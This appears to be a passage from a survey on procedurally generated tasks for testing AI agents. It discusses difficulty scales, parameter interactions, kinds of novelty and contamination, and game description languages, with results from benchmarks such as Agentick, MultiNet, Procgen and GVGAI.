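Most designers choose a few features that ought to make a task harder and adjust them together. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) does this with a single number from 0 to 1. It is a three-dimensional survival game with 20 generated tasks, and the agent has to find food in all of them. In the "jump" task, a higher number widens the chasm and narrows the stretch where the agent can cross it. In "stack", the blocks are already in place at 0, and at 1 the agent has to build a pyramid.

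Human play gives some evidence that the difficulty scale works. About 30 people played the 1,000 evaluation worlds in virtual reality. Leaving bugs aside, nobody beat 26 of the worlds at first. The unbeaten worlds that Albrecht and colleagues list all had a difficulty of 0.74 or higher, and most had the maximum of 1, compared with only about a fifth of all worlds. But most of the listed worlds also came from the four tasks that combine several skills, so a difficulty of 1 is not equally hard in every task.

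Agentick's four levels work in a similar way. Each level selects a range of generator settings for each of the 37 tasks. In BacktrackPuzzle, higher levels have more switches, larger rooms and a tighter limit on steps. In DynamicObstacles, they have more obstacles, faster obstacles and a larger grid. Berseth calls these ranges design choices and tested their order on four agents:

| Share of episodes solved | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
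|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.494 | 0.332 | 0.223 | 0.189 |
| PPO | 0.606 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.445 | 0.259 | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 0.647 | 0.467 | 0.369 | 0.303 |
| Mean | 0.548 | 0.334 | 0.215 | 0.173 |

PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained here on images of the grid. The fine-tuned Qwen model learned from 250,000 examples of moves by the reference programs. All four agents did worse at each higher difficulty level, so the order of the levels holds on average. But the steps are uneven, with the mean falling by 0.214 from easy to medium and by only 0.042 from hard to expert.

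The averages also hide large differences between tasks at the same difficulty level. At the hard level, GPT-5 mini and two other commercial models solved ToolUse almost every time but never solved five of the reasoning tasks, including GraphColoring and LightsOut.

The levels also mean different things for different agents. Berseth trained a separate PPO policy for each task at each level, with two million steps of practice, so PPO's fall from 0.606 to 0.104 reflects how much harder the expert tasks are to learn in that time. GPT-5 mini's fall reflects how much harder they are to do at first sight, because it had no practice. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes between acquiring a policy and applying one in this way, and the distinction may explain why PPO leads GPT-5 mini on easy tasks and trails it on all the others.

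Each level changes several parameters together, so a low score can't be traced to any one of them. Scores from FraMoTEC's plotter task have the same weakness. An agent that fails the expert version of DynamicObstacles may be unable to track many obstacles, react to fast ones or find its way across a large grid.

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It tests language models in text-based worlds of connected rooms. The easy worlds have 3 to 5 rooms and 6 to 10 objects, and the hard worlds have 16 to 20 rooms and 28 to 32 objects. The average reference solution grows only from 4.17 steps to 5.78, yet the model GLM-4.6 solved every task in the easy worlds and far fewer in the hard ones.

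Liu and colleagues attribute falling success mainly to longer solutions and tighter constraints, but the solutions are only a step and a half longer, which seems too little to explain the drop. Other features of a larger world could also be responsible. The agent has more places to search and more irrelevant objects to deal with. It also has more tasks, an average of 12.3 instead of 2.4, and carries the record of earlier tasks into later ones.

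They also gave the agents a quiz about each world, with questions such as where an object was or which key fitted a lock. GLM-4.6's quiz score stayed fairly stable while its task success fell. How difficult a world appears can therefore depend on whether difficulty is measured by task success or by quiz score.

### Varying two parameters separately

*AgentCE-Bench* varies the length of a task separately from how misleading it is. The agent must fill gaps in a schedule with five rows and seven columns. In the university course version, each gap has 25 candidate courses. Some break a rule for that gap, such as a maximum price of 460. Others are decoys, which fit the gap but break a rule for the whole schedule, such as a maximum total price of 10,895. Only one combination of courses satisfies every rule.

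The researchers varied the number of gaps (six values from 1 to 21) and the decoy budget (nine values from 0 to 25). They tested all 54 combinations in each of six domains, including meal planning and travel, for a total of 324 instances. In preliminary runs without decoys, the number of steps the agents took rose roughly in line with the number of gaps. With 15 gaps, the scores of three models fell as the decoy budget rose. In the main experiment, 13 models scored between 0.6% and 84.9%.

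The paper calls the two parameters orthogonal, meaning that an evaluator can set one without changing the other, but the effect of each depends on the other. With a budget of 21 decoys and only one gap, the agent has to find the right course among 22. With 21 gaps and one decoy for each, every gap has two plausible courses, which gives 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations. The agent can't try them all because it can check whether a schedule satisfies the overall rules only a limited number of times.

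A factorial design can reveal such effects if each combination has enough instances. Here, each domain has only one instance per combination, so each model's result for a combination is based on six instances, and one extra success changes it by 17 percentage points. The averages for a given number of gaps (54 instances) or a given budget (36 instances) are more reliable because they include more instances.

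### Tracing failures in mazes

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) uses controlled features to explain why agents fail. It introduces MultiNet v2.0, a test in which a model sees pictures of a maze from above and chooses one of six actions at each step. The instructions give the goal and the actions but do not explain what any object does.

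The mazes can contain keys and doors, switches and gates, distractors such as wrong keys and dead ends, and chains in which one mechanism blocks access to the next. The designers can add or remove each of these while leaving the pictures, actions and scoring the same. They built a pool of 214 mazes partly by hand and partly with a language model, then checked each one. In one check, they removed each mechanism to see whether the maze could still be solved, since a switch the agent can ignore would test nothing.

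A search program finds the smallest number of actions that solves each maze, including turns, pick-ups and uses of a mechanism. The researchers use this number as the maze's difficulty and to give partial credit:

$$\text{progress} = 1 - \frac{\text{fewest actions still needed at the end}}{\text{fewest actions needed at the start}}$$

If a maze takes 40 actions to solve and the agent stops where it still needs 10, its progress is 0.75. An agent beside the goal that has not opened the last door gets little credit if the key is far away.

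This number is exact, but it assumes an agent that already knows what every object does, and the results show that this leaves out much of the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B each attempted 50 mazes, and 6 of the 150 attempts succeeded. The models failed all 105 attempts at mazes with a switch and gate. In 38 of those attempts, the model stood on a working switch, where a single action would have opened the gate. The models used that action 132 times across all the switch mazes, but flipped a switch only twice.

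Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, solved 11 and 7 of the 50 mazes, all of them among the 15 without a switch. Astra tried to pick up a switch 63 times, as if it were a key, and Opus 5.5 did so 108 times. Both models also tried to open gates directly, as if they were doors.

The researchers conclude that the models fail to discover by experiment how an unfamiliar object works. The models had some success with keys and doors, which supports this conclusion, but the switch differs from them in more than familiarity. An agent can open a door from the next cell but has to stand on a switch to flip it. The switch is also drawn as a plain circle, while each key has the same colour as its door. The researchers acknowledge that the way the switch is drawn could explain the failures, and they propose adding other unfamiliar mechanisms.

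Keys were meant to be the familiar feature, but familiarity also made them difficult for Opus 5.5, which knew a different version of them. In this test, the agent has to stand on a key to pick it up, but in MiniGrid, the software the test is based on, it picks up a key from the next cell. Opus 5.5 tried the MiniGrid method 570 times and the correct one 7 times. All eight of its failures in mazes without switches ended with it trying the MiniGrid method.

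### Checking a difficulty scale

Evaluators still have to test a difficulty scale on real systems, even with help from language models. *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) asked language models to choose a generator's settings to produce tasks of a target difficulty. Their results varied widely, even with long reasoning. One experiment used τ-bench, a test in which an agent helps a simulated customer. Claude Opus 4.1 proposed new parameters for it, including how cooperative the customer is. These generally matched the target difficulties less closely than the human-designed parameters did, and they did not produce a smooth range of difficulty.

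The most basic check is whether success falls steadily as the parameter rises, since a parameter that seems to make tasks harder may not. In the key-and-door class, more doors should make a grid harder, but their walls take up space. With n = 7 and k = 3, each of the four rooms can be only one cell wide, and an agent can find each key by walking up and down a single column. A larger k could therefore help an agent that is bad at searching. The check is uninformative where success is already near zero, as on the five reasoning tasks in Agentick.

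The order of difficulty should also hold for different systems, and for people if the test is meant to compare them with machines. MultiNet v2.0 shows how the order can change. Among the three older models, the length of the shortest solution explained 17% of the variation in progress, more than any other parameter, and the number of gates explained 12%. But in mazes that take 45 actions or fewer, gates explained 26% and length only 1%.

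Part of this change is arithmetic, because a parameter's apparent importance depends on the range the evaluator chose for it. If every maze took the same number of actions, length would explain none of the variation, however much it mattered. But the models also differed. Over all 50 mazes, length explained 21% of the variation for Opus 4.8, 2% for Astra and less than 1% for Opus 5.5. Ranking the mazes by length would have been useful for the older model but almost useless for the newer ones. The researchers did not test people, so nobody knows whether people would find long mazes or switches harder.

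If the order of instances by difficulty differs between systems, no single difficulty value describes an instance for all of them. This also limits statistical models that estimate task difficulty and system ability together, since the simplest ones assume the same order for every system.

The order of difficulty can change even for a single model when the evaluator changes the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and its actions back to the environment. Harness changes certainly affect overall success. In Agentick, Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 0.023 to 0.228 when the harness prompted it to reason briefly before each move. In trials for MultiNet v2.0, three models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when they received a text description of the maze along with the picture, and in 5 of 45 with the picture alone. A difficulty value therefore applies to a task together with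 a harness.

Evaluators should also check whether parameters interact, as a moving goal and gaps in the agent's view can. Suppose that an agent's success rates on four kinds of grid are as follows:

| | 1 door | 3 doors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 cells | 90% | 80% |
| 15 by 15 cells | 80% | 30% |

A test with only two levels, the harder of which had both a larger grid and added doors, would show only the fall from 90% to 30%. The full table shows that either change alone lowers the score by 10 points and that most of the fall comes from combining them. The agent might, for example, forget on a long walk which doors it has already opened.

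A lack of feedback can cause such interactions, as it did with the combination lock. Hernández-Orallo makes the same point about any two-part task, where the search efforts add up if the agent can check each part separately and multiply if it can't. In an experiment in *AgentCE-Bench*, for example, making 10% or 30% of tool calls fail at random lowered one model's scores most on schedules with many gaps and decoys.

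Full factorial tests, which try every combination of parameter values, can require many episodes. Five parameters with four values each give 1,024 combinations, so running 25 seeds for each would take 25,600 episodes per system. Researchers therefore often change one feature at a time from a baseline, as the MultiNet team did to compare 12 versions of its harness and prompt. One version explained how every mechanism works, but the models did no better with it, solving 25 of 45 attempts compared with 27. This seems to count against the claim that the models fail because they don't discover what switches do.

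But the models in that trial also had text descriptions, while the main experiment used only pictures. Explanations might help only without text descriptions, and changing one feature at a time can't show that. Running the 35 switch mazes with pictures and a full explanation would test the claim directly.

Finally, instances with the same settings should be about equally hard. Suppose an agent solves half the grids at some setting. It might have an even chance on every grid, or it might always solve the same half and always fail the rest. To find out which, an evaluator has to run the agent several times on each instance. If the instances are equally hard, the agent's success rates on them should differ only by chance.

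The main results of all three recent tests come from a single attempt per agent on each instance, so they can't distinguish these cases. There is reason to expect difficulty to vary among *AgentCE-Bench* instances with the same two settings, because the generator divides the decoy budget unevenly. In the paper's example, 15 decoys fall on four of five gaps in groups of 7, 5, 2 and 1, which leaves 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations that satisfy the rules for individual gaps. With the same settings, three decoys in every gap would leave 1,024.

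The decoys also vary. The generator first looks for decoys that the agent can't detect until it has filled later gaps, and accepts more obvious ones after 30, 50 and 70 failed attempts. An evaluator can reduce this kind of variation by making its cause a parameter. In the key-and-door class, the evaluator would set both the total number of false keys and the number that lie closer to the start than the real one.

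## Do fresh tasks from a class test more than familiarity with it?

A task can be hard for most systems but easy for one that has practised on thousands like it. Drawing a new instance stops a system from repeating a memorized solution, but it may still have learned how the generator usually arranges the elements of a task. So what a fresh task tests depends on how it differs from the tasks the system and its developers have already seen.

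### Four kinds of novelty

Suppose an agent trains on two groups of grids from the key-and-door class: 7-by-7 grids with one to three doors, and 15-by-15 grids with one door. An evaluator can then give it something new in four ways:

| What is new | Example | What success rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Another 7-by-7 grid with two doors | The agent only memorized layouts |
| Combination of known values | A 15-by-15 grid with three doors | Its method works only for the pairings it trained on |
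| Held-out range | A 15-by-15 grid with six doors | Its method stops working after three doors |
| Class | A maze with switches and gates | Its method depends on keys and doors |

A new seed doesn't guarantee a new instance. With n = 3, k = 1 and d = 0, the key-and-door class has only 54 distinct grids. If an agent has trained on 200 random seeds, the next seed has about a 98% chance of producing a grid the agent has already seen. Evaluators should therefore compare the instances as well as the seeds.

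Whether a change counts as a held-out range or a new class depends on how the evaluator describes the class, so stating what changed matters more than the label. If the generator had a parameter for the type of mechanism, with the values "key" and "switch", a maze with switches would be a held-out value instead of a new class.

The four kinds also don't form a scale of difficulty. Walking across an empty room to a visible goal would be a new class of task for this agent, but it would probably be easier than a grid with six doors.

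### Contextual Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning researchers describe such differences formally with a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. The contextual version adds a context c, which the generator draws at the start of an episode and which stays fixed until the end. In the key-and-door class, c would consist of n, k, d and the seed. The environment distribution is p(c), the probability of drawing each context.

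Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this formalism to compare tests in which an agent gets no practice on the test tasks. The evaluator chooses one set of contexts for training and another for testing. In simplified notation, the generalization gap of an agent π is

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \bar{R}(\pi, C_{train}) - \bar{R}(\pi, C_{test})$$

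R̄ is the agent's average total reward over contexts drawn from the set. An agent that averages 0.95 in training and 0.60 on the test has a gap of 0.35. An agent that moves at random might average 0.05 on both and have no gap, so Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score.

A context can change the starting state, the agent's observations, the environment's behaviour or the reward. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state and only 19 vary the environment's behaviour, because rearranging objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable rules. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), contexts vary the environment's behaviour by changing physical properties such as gravity and friction, and the agent has to cope without observing their values.

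Kirk and colleagues' main criticism is of tests where the evaluator can choose only a seed. The seed sets many features of a level at once, so the evaluator can decide how many levels an agent trains on but not which features will be new in the test. To find out why an agent failed, the evaluator would have to label the generated levels or examine how the generator works.

Controlling a task's parameters allows more precise conclusions than varying random seeds. In the survey's example, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 0.9 combines values the agent has only met separately, while a test with friction 0.2 goes outside the training range. An agent that passes the first test and fails the second can handle new combinations of familiar values but not values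 outside the range, which no collection of random seeds would reveal.

Kirk and colleagues want to keep random generation because parameters alone rarely produce enough variety. They recommend that the evaluator control the features that matter and the generator fill in the rest. MiniHack, a set of tools for building dungeon games, works this way.

The formalism can describe a simulator and the real world as two sets of contexts in one process. This lets an evaluator state exactly which contexts are new, but not how different they are.

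### How many levels did game-playing agents need?

The best-known experiments on new seeds are in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 OpenAI paper by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character has to get from the far left of each level to a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on unseen levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The best agent trained on a new level in every episode, about two million in total.

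In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to 16 games, including CoinRun, and called the set Procgen. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, always for 200 million time steps. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* reports that agents begin to generalize at 500 to 1,000 levels.

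In many of the games, agents trained on more levels also did better on the training levels themselves, once the set was large enough. If the agents were only memorizing, they should have done worse, since more levels are harder to memorize. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the easier levels in a large set help an agent learn skills that it can use on the harder ones.

They also ran a version in which the levels always came in the same order, and an agent moved on only after completing the current one. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, even though scores from the training sequence alone would have suggested steady progress.

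These experiments show that new seeds can expose memorization, at least in small neural networks that start with no knowledge. They show less about agents that scored as well on new seeds as on training seeds. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that had learned to seek coins and one that had learned to run right would score the same on every new level. Distinguishing them would require changing the class, for example by moving the coin.

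### From easy tasks to hard ones, and from one environment to another

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied larger changes with language models. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (here meaning the adjustable numbers inside the model), in five text environments:

- WebShop is a simulated shopping website.
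- SearchQA asks questions that the agent answers with a search engine.
- TextCraft is about crafting items, as in the game Minecraft.
- ALFWorld is a household where the agent looks for objects and uses them.
- BabyAI is a gridworld with instructions.

The researchers first split the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones, according to how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them. They then trained on one half and tested on both. The table gives the larger model's scores on the hard tasks, out of 100:

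| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60.1 points, which is 94% of the gain from training on hard tasks. The proportion was about the same in ALFWorld and BabyAI but only about 64% in SearchQA.

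Kirk and colleagues had warned that there is no reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to succeed on parameter values outside the training range. These results are much better than that warning would suggest, but they don't refute it, because a language model has already learned a great deal before this training starts. The "hard" tasks are also defined as those the untrained model often failed, and it may have failed partly because it hadn't learned to operate the website. It would learn that just as well from easy tasks as from hard ones. A cleaner test would hold out a range of one parameter, such as the number of conditions a product has to meet.

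Changing the environment had a very different result. For this part, the researchers trained each model on all the tasks in one environment and tested it in the other four:

| Larger model trained in | Gain in the same environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

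On average, the larger model gained about 41 points where it had trained and 3.44 elsewhere. The smaller model's average gains were about 51 and 3.32 points.

Some large effects don't show in the averages. Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's score in WebShop from 28.59 to 47.07. Xi and colleagues attribute the gain to a skill that both environments need. The untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box, while the trained one had learned to search for the key details. Training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and they conclude that the model came to rely on that list and struggled without it.

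This explanation suggests that part of the poor transfer comes from the harness, because the new environment changed the format of observations and actions as well as the task. An evaluator could separate the two effects by testing the BabyAI model in BabyAI without the list. If the score collapsed there too, losing the list would be enough to explain the failure in WebShop.

Training in several environments helped, and a model trained in all five, either one after another or mixed together, did well in all of them. This shows that one model can learn five classes, but it doesn't show whether the model could cope with a sixth, because there was no unfamiliar environment left to test it in.

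### New numbers in old mathematics problems

The developers of the Procgen agents knew exactly which levels the agents had not been trained on. Outsiders rarely know which problems were in a commercial language model's training data, so some researchers compare the model's score on well-known problems with its score on altered copies.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of school-level word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Average scores fell by 0.3 to 9.2 points, depending on the model. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, dropped only from 95.2% to 94.9%, but some smaller models seem to have relied partly on having seen the original problems.

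A second change lowered scores more. The researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. Even the least affected model's score fell by 17.5%. In the key-and-door class, adding such a remark corresponds to raising d from 0 to 1, which changes a parameter as well as the seed.

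Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of change in *MATH-Perturb*, which uses 279 difficult competition problems. The original method still solves one set of altered problems but not the other. On the set that needs a different method, o1-mini's score fell by about 16 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's by about 13. Some models applied the familiar method without checking whether it still worked. But these problems may also be harder for someone who has never seen the originals, so the fall may reflect added difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

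Developers have since replaced all these models with much stronger ones, so the results are useful mainly for showing that two sets of "fresh" problems from the same source can give very different impressions of a model, depending on what the researchers changed.

### A public generator is also a supply of training data

A template for test problems can produce training problems just as easily. *Reasoning Gym* (2025), by Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, is a library built to generate training problems. It has more than 100 generators in subjects such as algebra, logic and graph theory, each with a program that checks the answers. Developers can set the difficulty, generate as many problems as they like, and use the checkers' results as the reward for reinforcement learning.

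Using such a library as a test guarantees very little novelty. A developer may have trained a system on every generator in the library, over the full range of each parameter, so the test problems could differ from the training problems only in their seeds.

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), an open-source environment, also generates the classes. A language model invents a domain, such as a day spa, and writes a database, tools to operate it, an instruction, a solution and a program that checks the result. It then makes the task harder in stages, for example by adding database entries, useless tools or a budget. Another model attempts each version 20 times, and the version is accepted only if the success rate is within a target range. By May 2026, this process had produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains.

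Prime Intellect trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on these tasks, leaving out the easiest level. Its average reward rose from 30% to about 70% in 200 training steps. An evaluator using the same tasks as a test would have seen the score more than double, but couldn't have told from the score alone whether the model had become better at anything else.

A second experiment addressed that question with a different model and method. The company took a base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and trained it to imitate 4,417 recorded attempts at the tasks. The model's score rose from 18.9% to 52.3% on BFCL, an outside test of whether models call software functions correctly, and from 0.6% to 12.1% on part of MCP-Atlas, which requires longer sequences of tool use.

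The model clearly learned something that carried over to tasks from other sources. But it started near zero on MCP-Atlas and may have mainly needed to learn the format for calling a tool. The smaller gain on the longer tasks fits this explanation. The company could check it by training one copy of the base model on only the simplest tasks and another on the whole range. If both improved equally on the outside tests, the extra domains and difficulty levels would have added nothing to the gain.

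With enough computing time, a developer can train a system to score highly on a public task generator. Such training is still legitimate, since systems acquire skills through practice.

### Novelty for the developer

One of the main complaints in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) is that fresh tasks from a class may test only familiarity with that class. The paper distinguishes situations that are new to the system from situations that are new to both the system and its developer, and calls success in the latter "developer-aware generalization". A program that solves unfamiliar grids because its developer wrote a routine for finding keys generalizes only in the first sense, since the developer anticipated that the grids would contain keys.

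Training data can replace a programmer's knowledge of the task. Chollet describes a program that stores situations together with good actions and looks up the most similar stored situation for each new one. Given unlimited examples from a generator, the program will eventually have a close match for every situation, without any understanding of the task. Chollet therefore classes CoinRun as a test of "local generalization", the ability to handle new samples from a known distribution.

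To measure how much generalization a test demands, Chollet compares two programs. One is the shortest program that would have done perfectly on the training tasks, and the other is the shortest that does well enough on the test tasks. The generalization difficulty is

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{test solution} \mid \text{training solution})}{H(\text{test solution})}$$

H is Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length. The numerator is the number of bits needed to turn the training solution into the test solution. A value of 0 means the training solution already works on the test, and a value near 1 means it hardly helps.

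Suppose the shortest program that can handle grids with false keys is 400 bits long. If the training grids had no false keys, the training solution might fetch the nearest key, and adding a check for false ones might take 100 bits. The generalization difficulty would be 100/400 = 0.25. If the training grids included plenty of false keys, the difficulty would be 0. If there was only one training grid, the shortest program that solves it perfectly might be a list of 13 moves. That list would contain almost no information about the general method, so the difficulty would be close to 1.

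A new seed can therefore require a lot of generalization after one training level and none after 10,000, which fits the Procgen results. The developer-aware version of the formula also covers the developer's contribution, because its conversion program can use everything in the system before training. If the developer had built in a check for false keys, the difficulty in the first case would fall from 0.25 towards 0, even though the training grids had no false keys.

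Like the Legg–Hutter measure, these values can't be calculated exactly and depend on the reference machine. The formula also starts from the shortest training solution, which a real neural network is unlikely to find. It is useful because it makes clear that a task's novelty depends on what is already in the system. For a language model trained on much of the internet, "everything in the system" may include the generator's source code.

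### Does one fixed program make a weak test?

In addition to his concern about training data, Chollet objects to generating tasks from a static "master" program because reverse-engineering that program would be "sufficient to fully solve all tasks". He presumes the program is simple, since the test's developer had to write it. For his own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, he made most of the 1,000 tasks by hand and kept 200 of them private.

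This is too strong as a general claim. A short program can generate random chess positions, and reading the program doesn't help anyone find the best move. Knowing how a task was constructed is enough to solve it only if the construction reveals the solution.

A program can exploit the way a generator builds its tasks. In the key-and-door class, the generator always puts each key somewhere the agent can reach before it needs the door, so a program that relies on this never has to handle being locked out. CoinRun has 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion, so a program with a copy of the generator and enough computing time could regenerate the levels until one matched what it saw, then read off the parts still out of view. Evaluators can prevent this by using much longer seeds and keeping them secret.

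Chollet also recommends avoiding tasks "for which new data can be generated at will", which would exclude every public generator. Yet he acknowledges that handmade tasks are slow to produce and may not be varied enough. As a compromise, he suggests a "teacher" program that keeps learning to produce new and interesting tasks, drawing on an outside source such as the real world so that it doesn't run out of them.

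Prime Intellect's environment resembles this proposal because a model keeps inventing domains and builds harder tasks on earlier ones. But that model doesn't learn from writing the tasks, and its inventions come from its training data. They may therefore be less novel to another language model trained on similar data than to a person.

### Keeping the tasks new

An evaluator can keep the generator private to cut off the unlimited supply of practice tasks, but outsiders then can't check it for faults, such as the moving goal that no agent could reach. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. Secrecy protects little if the class is easy to guess, because anyone who hears that a test involves keys and doors can quickly write a similar generator.

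Holding out a range of parameter values takes less work and lets everyone inspect the generator. It works well when the evaluator also controls the training, as in the Procgen experiments. When the generator is public and an outside developer trains the system, the evaluator has to trust the developer not to train on the held-out values. The results of Xi and colleagues also suggest that a system may need to train on only the easy part of the range to do well on the rest.

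Hidden classes give the strongest protection. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that the organisers of a 2020 competition added four new games to the 16 public Procgen games to evaluate the entries. AI GameStore, a more recent test built from many games, also keeps its test games private. Chollet suggests that an independent arbiter create several variants of a game after a developer has trained a system on the original. The score would be the amount of practice the system needs to reach a set level in each variant, so a system that has to learn each one from scratch would do badly even if it eventually mastered them all.

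The drawback of hidden classes is that someone has to design and check each one, and every use makes it less secret. Four games are also a small sample, so an entry's rank may depend on which four the organisers happened to make. Hidden games from the same designers can also share a lot with the public ones. All 16 original Procgen games use the same 15 actions and the same image size.

It takes the least effort for developers to disclose whether a system trained on the test's generator, with which parameter values, and whether it trained on similar generators. Agentick's results are easier to interpret because Berseth says which model learned from the suite's own solved examples. Developers of large language models may not know all of this about their training data, and outsiders can't verify what they report. Undisclosed practice makes a score weaker evidence of general ability, so evaluators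 need some way to detect it.

One way to detect familiarity is to change a rule the system may already know. In the MultiNet mazes, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pick up keys by the MiniGrid method, which revealed that it was familiar with that software. The researchers had not set out to detect this, but an evaluator could do so by running each task under the usual rule and under an altered one that is no harder for a beginner. The cart-pole experiment showed that swapping left and right is such a change. If a system does much better with the usual controls, the difference roughly measures how much of its performance comes from practice.

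## Can a supply of new games serve as a general test?

Hidden classes protect a test well, but someone has to invent each one. Games are an obvious source because people have already invented many and keep making more. Most games also come with clear rules, a score and levels that get harder, which an evaluator would otherwise have to build.

### Sampling games from a description language

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposes games as a practical substitute for the set of all computable environments. It keeps the weighted sum of the Legg–Hutter measure but restricts it to games that always end and have a limited score. The evaluator writes the games in a game description language, and an interpreter program turns each description into a playable game.

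They define the complexity of a game μ as

$$K(\mu) = l(\mu) + \log \tau(\mu)$$

where l is the length of its description and τ is the expected computing time for one episode. The description doesn't have to be the shortest possible one, so the evaluator can calculate K. If the game includes an opponent, such as a chess program, the opponent's length and computing time count too. As in Legg and Veness's test, the evaluator draws simpler games more often and averages the agent's scores.

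Schaul and colleagues also let the agent practise without being scored. It has a time budget for each game and decides when to stop practising, and only the episodes after that count. The agent can therefore experiment without losing points, and it gains nothing by playing badly at first to look like a fast learner.

They expected many randomly drawn games to be trivial or impossible, but argued that this would hardly affect the ranking. Every agent fails the impossible games and every minimally capable agent solves the trivial ones, so the interesting games determine the order. Testing this way is still inefficient, because if 95 of 100 games are useless, the evaluator has to run all 100 to get a ranking based on five.

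A good language would reduce this waste. Schaul and colleagues wanted one that can express many kinds of game, keeps descriptions short, and mostly produces games in which better players score higher. They warned that these aims conflict, as they do in the languages researchers have used.

### What the languages can express

In the Stanford General Game Playing competition, programs receive the rules of games they have never seen and must play them. The Stanford Game Description Language defines a game's objects, the relations between them and the legal moves. It covers only games with a finite set of separate positions, fully visible to every player. This excludes poker, where players hide their cards, and any game with continuous movement. Schaul and colleagues add that the language favours board games, and that even tic-tac-toe takes two pages to describe. The same game takes six lines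 in Ludi, a language designed only for board games.

Differences between description languages matter when a test gives more weight to games with shorter descriptions. A game with a short description in one language may have a long one in another, so the choice of language biases the test in the same way as the choice of reference machine.

Programs in the Stanford competition also get a complete description of each game. This favours reasoning over learning, because a program that can work out good moves from the rules doesn't have to discover anything by playing.

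The Video Game Description Language covers two-dimensional arcade games instead. A description lists the kinds of object, what happens when two of them touch, and how the game ends. In the key-and-door class, one line could make a key disappear when the player touches it and turn the player into a version that carries the key. A separate text map gives the layout of each level, so an evaluator can change the layout and the rules independently. The language suits games in which most events happen when objects touch, but a negotiation or a detective story would be very hard to express in it.

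General Video Game AI (GVGAI) is a framework for testing agents on games in this language. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapted its 118 games for language models. At each step, the model receives the rules in English, the map as text, the player's position and the available actions. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, attempted 540 levels of these games twice each. It won about 10% of its attempts and never won on 477 of the levels.

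The researchers then tested nine models on six games, with 25 attempts per game. The table compares three of the stronger models with Olets, a search program that won an international GVGAI competition:

| Attempts won | Gemini 3 Flash | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R3.2 | Olets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 80% | 80% | 28% | 100% |
| Escape | 96% | 44% | 60% | 68% |
| Zelda | 76% | 72% | 64% | 76% |
| Sokoban, generated levels | 68% | 52% | 56% | 24% |
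| Sokoban, human-made levels | 4% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Boulderdash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% |

None of the nine models ever won Boulderdash, where the player has to avoid fast enemies and can be trapped by falling boulders. Olets has an advantage there because it can simulate possible moves before choosing one, while the language models have to predict the results themselves.

The two sets of Sokoban levels are more informative. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck. Both sets use the same rules and similar grid sizes, but a generator made one and human designers made the other. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of its attempts on the generated levels and 4% on the human-made ones. The human-made levels need longer plans and more care to avoid irreversible mistakes. A generator can therefore supply any number of new levels and still leave out the difficult ones.

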